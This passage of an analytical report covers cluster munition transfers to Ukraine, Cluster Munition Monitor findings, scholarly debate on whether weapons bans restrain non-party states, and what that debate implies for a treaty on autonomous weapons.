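| ATACMS M39 missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
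| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |
| **All three** | **49,594** | | **10,151,956** |

The American military retired the M509A1 in 1994, along with the howitzers that fired it. At dud rates of 14 to 23%, the rockets and shells in this deal would leave between 1.4 and 2.3 million unexploded submunitions in Ukraine. The State Department noted that Ukraine already had weapons of the same or a similar type, so earlier transfers helped justify this one. Bulgarian companies were also to take part, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor. Bulgaria belongs to the Convention, which forbids members to assist with transfers, so the companies' role would raise doubts about Bulgaria's compliance.

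### What Cluster Munition Monitor counts

Most public information about the use and production of cluster munitions worldwide comes from Cluster Munition Monitor, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Cluster Munition Coalition publish each year. Human Rights Watch (2026) acknowledges that it helped found the coalition and contributes to the report. The 2026 edition covers use from mid-2025 to mid-2026 and casualties in 2025.

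The Monitor separates confirmed use from allegations, and then considers who fired the weapon. Investigators can often identify a cluster munition from its remnants, as Human Rights Watch did with the missile at Vuhledar and its warhead. Remnants are weaker evidence of who fired when several forces have the same weapon, so the Monitor confirms the use of cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026 but does not name the user.

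The Monitor confirms that five states, all outside the Convention, used cluster munitions in the latest period. Russia and Ukraine continued to use them against each other, and Myanmar used them in its civil war. Thailand fired them into Cambodia during the two countries' border conflict in 2025, and Iran used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. The Monitor could not verify reports of use by Israel or the United States in Iran, by Israel in Lebanon, by Pakistan in Afghanistan or by Houthi forces against Israel.

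It recorded 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, its second-highest annual total, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), another of the coalition's founders. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, and leftover duds caused the other 117. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the total. Civilians made up 87% of the casualties whose status was known. The true total is probably higher because many casualties go unreported. Year-to-year changes also partly reflect how well casualties can be counted in a war zone.

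Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), the coalition's press release, lists 18 countries that make cluster munitions "or reserve the right to do so". They include Singapore, whose only manufacturer left the business in 2015, and the United States, where the Monitor found plans for future production but no current production. The Monitor found evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Nine is the better measure of what the industry is doing, because a country can be among the 18 just for refusing to rule production out.

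Campaigners for the Convention write the Monitor, so they have a reason to stress harm by outsiders and good conduct by members. It counts in their favour that they report setbacks for the ban and have refused to endorse the allegations against Israel and the United States, two countries they often criticise. Their central claim is that no member has been confirmed to have used cluster munitions since the Convention was adopted in 2008. If investigators trace the strike in May 2026 to the army of Mali, which is a member, it would be the first confirmed violation of the ban on use.

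### Restraint or reputation

Campaigners cite denials and protests by states outside the Convention as evidence that the stigma it attaches to cluster munitions influences them too. A government would be unlikely to deny using a weapon it considered acceptable. But it may deny using cluster munitions to protect its reputation and still continue to use them.

Russia admits to holding cluster munitions but denies using them in Ukraine, although a senior Pentagon official estimated that it had probably scattered tens of millions of submunitions there in the first year of the war. In July 2023 Vladimir Putin threatened to use cluster munitions if Ukraine did, implying that Russia had not yet used them. The Russian government evidently saw some disadvantage in admitting use, but this did not stop its forces from using the weapons.

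When attacked with cluster munitions, Cambodia and Israel also used the weapons' stigma against their enemies without accepting the ban themselves. Heng Ratana, who runs Cambodia's mine clearance agency, accused Thailand of scattering 6 to 7 million submunitions across 349 villages and said this violated humanitarian and human rights law. The Monitor confirms that Thailand used cluster munitions, but the number comes from one side of the conflict. That many submunitions would fill roughly 68,000 to 80,000 shells of a common American type, which holds 88 each. Cambodia has praised the Convention's humanitarian aims but has not joined it. Israel, another non-party, protested over Iran's cluster strikes while an Israeli state-owned company was under contract to make cluster shells for the United States.

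The American record on use is better evidence, because it concerns what a military did. The last confirmed American strike with cluster munitions was in Yemen in December 2009, and the US government has neither acknowledged nor denied it. The Air Force said it used none in the campaign against Islamic State, although it had them available throughout. Stigma and the approval rule in the Gates policy may have contributed to this.

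There are reasons to doubt that stigma was the main cause of the long gap in American use. Large-scale use ended in 2003, five years before the treaty, and the wars that followed offered few of the massed formations for which the Pentagon says it needs the weapon. The 2026 war with Iran was a harder test of American restraint, and allegations of American use in it remain unconfirmed. The United States has also given cluster munitions to Ukraine and ordered new ones for itself, which is hard to reconcile with a settled decision not to use them. It seems to have held back mainly while it had little military need for them.

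The United States voted in 2018 for UN resolutions that condemned Syria's use of cluster munitions, a few months after Shanahan had let the US military keep its own for longer. American officials could argue that reliable cluster munitions are lawful, but the shells they later sent to Ukraine did not meet the reliability standard that Congress had set.

### The members' answer in Vientiane

The Convention's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. A paper the secretariat prepared for the meeting (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) listed slower growth in membership, the first withdrawal, and rising use, transfer and production by non-parties. Some non-parties came to show support. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam s'engage pour un monde sans mines ni armes à sous-munitions* (2026) reported that Vietnam, one of these countries, backed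 efforts to prevent the use of cluster munitions.

Laos, which chaired the conference, had circulated a draft declaration in July, published as the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). In it, members would "deeply regret" the withdrawal, condemn the use of cluster munitions "by any actor, under any circumstances", and promise to "foster the stigma" against the weapon and press more states to join. They would also admit that progress on membership had been slower than expected. The draft did not name Lithuania, Russia, the United States or any other offender. It was milder on production and transfer than on use, in that members would discourage both and call on states to stop. Human Rights Watch wanted the conference to condemn both outright.

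The conference kept the strong wording on use. Heng Ratana said afterwards that it had condemned any use by any party and called for an immediate halt, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The members also have a new five-year action plan, which the draft declaration described as their guide for 2027 to 2031.

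## What scholars conclude, and what it implies for autonomous weapons

Political scientists disagree about whether a treaty can change the conduct of states that reject it. Some think shaming, pressure from allies and the need to justify themselves restrain even governments that never sign. Others think governments gave up cluster munitions while they had little use for them and returned to them when they became useful again. The answer matters for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners for a treaty on those weapons want to repeat what the cluster munition campaign did.

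### Pressure on states that stay out

The argument that a weapons treaty can put pressure on countries outside it began with landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Richard Price, who studied the campaign in 1998, described how it turned a routine weapon into one that governments had to justify using. Campaigners published casualty figures from field hospitals and photographs of amputees. They likened mines to chemical weapons, which most governments already treated as unusable, and named the governments that objected to a ban. As more countries gave up their mines, the others had to explain why they kept theirs.

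In his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Adam Bower found that several countries outside the mine ban treaty had partly adapted to it and supported an eventual complete ban, according to E-International Relations' *Review*. He concluded that great powers could not simply ignore expectations they officially rejected. But he also found that non-parties sought other legal arrangements that would let them keep using mines under narrower conditions. The United States did much the same with cluster munitions when it pursued a weaker CCW protocol until 2011.

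The mine ban has weakened since Bower wrote. Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* records the Finnish defence minister's statement in December 2024 that Finland was considering leaving the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia. Finland completed its withdrawal in January 2026. If the norm could not keep a threatened member in the treaty, it is unlikely to restrain a state that never joined.

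Margarita Petrova studied Britain, the best-documented case of pressure over cluster munitions. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia took part in the Oslo Process but argued until the end for banning only old types with high dud rates. They then joined a treaty that banned all the cluster munitions they owned, including recent purchases. A European online course on arms control, which draws on Petrova's work, describes these governments as "rhetorically entrapped". They had publicly accepted that the problem was humanitarian, so they had to show that the types they wanted to keep did not cause humanitarian harm. The failures of Israel's M85 in Lebanon made that very hard.

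Britain joined the convention, however, so its case shows how pressure can affect governments during negotiations, once they have agreed to seek a ban. The United States stayed out of the talks and never made the commitment that bound Britain.

Writing in Just Security in 2023, in the week of the Convention's fifteenth anniversary, Bonnie Docherty argued that the stigma it created had pressed some non-parties to stop using cluster munitions, and gave the United States as her example. She added that NATO states had rejected Ukraine's request for the weapons, but the United States granted it about six weeks after her article. The dates also weaken her example, because she counts American restraint from 2003, five years before the treaty.

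This argument would have good support if a non-party, or a company based in one, made a real sacrifice by giving up something useful and legal, and cited the ban or its allies' objections. A few cases come close. World Politics Review, a foreign affairs magazine, reported in 2023 that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman had pulled out of a contract two years earlier, and attributed this to stigma, though the contract was only for testing the shelf life of American stocks. Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania, all non-parties, have promised not to use cluster munitions outside their own territory, but they give up little if they expect to fight at home.

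Allies' conduct in 2023 counts against the argument. According to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), most of the governments with a treaty duty to discourage American use of cluster munitions declined to criticise the shipments to Ukraine, and some of the shells passed through Germany, a member of the convention.

Surveys could test whether the treaty affects public opinion in countries that have not joined it. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents in one such country that most countries have banned cluster munitions, then compare the two halves' support for using or exporting them. Much lower support among those told would show that the treaty can increase domestic political opposition to these weapons, but not that governments heed that opposition in wartime.

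### The argument from military need

Realists, who explain state behavior in terms of power and security, expect governments to ban only weapons they can spare. On this view, states adopted the treaty when cluster munitions were already becoming obsolete. Guided weapons with a single warhead could do more of the jobs cluster munitions had been used for, and the wars of the time involved few massed formations to fire at. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and a long artillery war revived demand for cluster munitions.

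In *Beyond Black and White* (2023), an interview he gave with his colleague Elvira Rosert, the German political scientist Frank Sauer explained why cluster munitions appealed to Ukraine. An ordinary shell has to land in a trench to hurt the soldiers inside, while a cluster shell scatters submunitions over the whole position. Data from Vietnam suggest that this makes cluster shells about eight times more lethal. That mattered a great deal to Ukraine, which was short of guns, barrels and shells.

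The order of events supports this view, because American use and purchases fell before the treaty and the Pentagon dropped its deadline once it was planning for wars against large armies. Lithuania's case also fits, although campaigners have used it to argue the opposite. Human Rights Watch (2025) calls stigma the Convention's biggest accomplishment and notes that Lithuania never made, stockpiled or used cluster munitions, despite a potentially threatening neighbour. But in 2024 Lithuanian defence officials began to call the weapon necessary, and the country left the Convention.

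Petrova disputed the realist account in 2018, arguing that campaigners had moved decisions about the use of force out of a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats and into public debate, where military usefulness no longer settled the matter. Cluster munitions support her argument well, because governments rated them more useful than landmines and the humanitarian problem was smaller, yet Britain and others gave up modern stocks. Realists have trouble explaining why those countries did so, but much less trouble explaining why others stayed out of the convention.

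A non-party that had cluster munitions, suitable targets and no adequate substitute, yet still held back, would refute the argument from need. Israel is the closest example, because it has fought repeatedly since its last confirmed use in 2006. It would no longer be an example if investigators confirmed the recent allegations of use in Lebanon.

Another weakness of the argument is that anyone can infer "need" afterwards from a government's use of the weapon. The argument explains something only if the need can be shown separately, as it could in 2023, when Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. Need also does not explain why Russia denies using cluster munitions.

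### Breaking a norm and rejecting it

To tell whether an argument about a norm damages it, Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, separate disputes over application from disputes over validity. People who argue about application accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there, while those who dispute its validity deny that it should bind anyone. Disputes over application are normal, because no drafter foresees every case, and they can strengthen a norm by making it more precise. If the United States breaks the ban on torture but defends this as an exception, and other governments condemn it, they all still treat the ban as valid.

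Erosion has different signs. Opponents attack the norm itself, the dispute never settles, violations spread, and people stop calling them violations.

The two scholars later tested the idea with colleagues in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). They compared four current norms (the bans on torture and commercial whaling, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, and the duty to prosecute international crimes) with two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade. None of the six cases involved a weapons ban. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to survive when the dispute was about how to apply them and did not become permanent. In the current cases, whether challengers turned against a norm depended on how fair they thought international institutions were. In the historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

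Rosert applied the distinction in July 2023, five days after the United States announced the transfer to Ukraine. She saw no relevant government questioning the reasons for the ban. President Biden had called the decision "difficult", Ukraine had promised to record where it fired the shells, and both presented the transfer as a last resort. She therefore thought the debate might strengthen the norm, though she acknowledged this was perhaps "wishful thinking".

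Events since then have gone against her. The transfers lasted longer than the few months officials had expected, Lithuania rejected the ban outright, and the United States went from abstaining on the UN resolution supporting the Convention to voting against it. The Ukrinform opinion article *NATO's Collective Defense vs. the Cluster Munitions Convention* calls the treaty "utopian" and a product of a different security environment.

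Some academic work has moved in the same direction. Zając, in *Cluster Munitions for Ukraine*, argues that critics overlook Ukraine's lack of alternatives, the threat to its existence and its use of the shells on its own, already heavily mined land. He also criticises the whole practice of regulating weapons by prohibition, and so disputes the validity of the ban. He defended the shells as a less harmful type, supplied in limited amounts as a stopgap, but that description does not fit the large stock of old Turkish munitions that Washington was ready to let Ukraine have in 2026.

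Rosert's reading was problematic from the start because it depends on which norm one means. The United States has called cluster munitions legitimate weapons since 2008, so it has always contested the validity of a total ban. It accepted a weaker rule, which was to keep the dud rate low and keep the weapon away from civilians. The argument in Washington in 2023 was about applying that rule.

The total ban still appears to be holding among the Convention's members, since investigators have not confirmed that any of them has used cluster munitions. The clearest evidence that it is weakening would be more members withdrawing, or members no longer objecting when others use the weapons. If the transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine end once it has enough ordinary shells, that would support Rosert's view after all.

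### Carrying the strategy over to autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs founded in 2013, includes veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Its supporters argue that even if the major powers did not join, a strong treaty would restrain them, their suppliers and their investors. The campaign's *Campaigners Kit* (2020) cites both earlier bans as proof that governments can move negotiations out of the CCW, where one state can block the rest, and write a good treaty elsewhere.

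Rosert and Sauer support regulating autonomous weapons but doubt that the strategy used against mines and cluster munitions fits them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* challenges the claim that these weapons are unlawful because machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against mines and cluster munitions, but here it could backfire, because autonomous weapons would become acceptable once someone built one that could make the distinction. Rosert and Sauer would rather base the case on human dignity, arguing that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

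They also object that autonomy is a function, not a distinct kind of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and its degree can change from one task to the next. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a remote pilot, which makes it hard to say which weapons deserve the stigma. Autonomous weapons cause no typical injury that campaigners could show the public, and when these scholars made their argument in 2020, there were no casualty figures or images of victims either. The weapons also have high military value because they react faster than a human operator, need fewer people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

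| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of ban | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 | None |
| Forum | CCW | Outside the CCW | Outside the CCW | CCW so far |
| Leading governments | Sweden, France | Canada | Norway | None by 2020 |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | Blast and fragment wounds, some of them years later | None |
| Military value | Low | Campaigners disputed it | Higher than mines | High |

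Campaigners have answers to most of these objections. They say that the lack of victims is a reason to act early, before military investment makes autonomous weapons common, and that the ban on blinding lasers shows governments can outlaw a weapon before armies field it. But few armies wanted blinding lasers. On military value, campaigners can point to Britain and the other states that gave up cluster munitions they considered useful.

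They answer the objection about functions by proposing a treaty with two tiers. In Docherty's description, the first tier would prohibit systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people can understand and predict what they do, and would limit the time and area in which they operate. Many campaigners would also prohibit systems that target people. The two-tier proposal is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommend, a positive duty to keep humans in control, so the two sides now disagree less about what a treaty should contain than about whether stigma could make states that refuse to join comply with it.

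The cluster munition record supports the sceptics on that question. The Convention arrived when demand for the weapon was falling, and countries outside it showed less restraint once demand returned. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face strong demand for them from the start. Pressure on companies would also be harder to organise. Investors could exclude Textron for making one identifiable bomb, but autonomy may be a software feature in many products.

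### What the rule on sensor-fuzed weapons offers drafters

The Convention's drafters dealt with a weapon whose makers said technology had solved the problem. They began the exemption with its purpose, "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", then listed the five features an exempt munition must have.

Two parts of this approach would carry over to autonomous weapons. The drafters did not exempt weapons based on a claimed failure rate, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise refuse to exempt them based on a manufacturer's accuracy figures. A weapon must also meet all five conditions to be exempt, so a state cannot use one safeguard to make up for the lack of another. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be to require limits on area, duration and type of target together.

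Autonomous weapons differ greatly from cluster munitions, though. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but nobody can see from the outside how autonomous a weapon is, and a software update could quickly change that.

The exemption is also in tension with the new campaign, because it requires each submunition to be able to "detect and engage a single target object". The German and French-Swedish shells that meet this requirement therefore find and attack vehicles without further human action, which is close to how the CCW talks define an autonomous weapon. In 2008 that ability counted as a protection for civilians, and drafters of a new treaty would have to decide whether it still does. Under the two-tier proposal, such shells could remain lawful, since each submunition searches a limited area for a short time and looks for vehicles.

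### Where the talks stand

The UN's Human Rights Council took up autonomous weapons in May 2013, and the CCW did so the following year. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW for another forum after one failed review conference, while the campaign to ban autonomous weapons stayed through two, partly because of the pandemic.

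By May 2023, ninety-one countries wanted a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but that month's CCW session agreed on little more than that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Docherty called this true but rather obvious. The United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea preferred voluntary measures, and Russia obstructed even those.

The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that the CCW's members agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The outlet also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia had resisted binding rules.

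The CCW's members agreed in November 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions and gave up four years later. Supporters of a ban could turn to the Oslo Process, which was already under way. For autonomous weapons, Docherty wants governments to set up a separate process again or use the UN General Assembly, which negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either route would allow votes, and an independent process could require participants to accept the goal of a treaty from the start. Rosert and Sauer would first try to change the CCW, where consensus is a custom that members could in theory replace with majority voting. Voting would stop Russia or the United States from blocking a text, but neither would have to join the resulting treaty.
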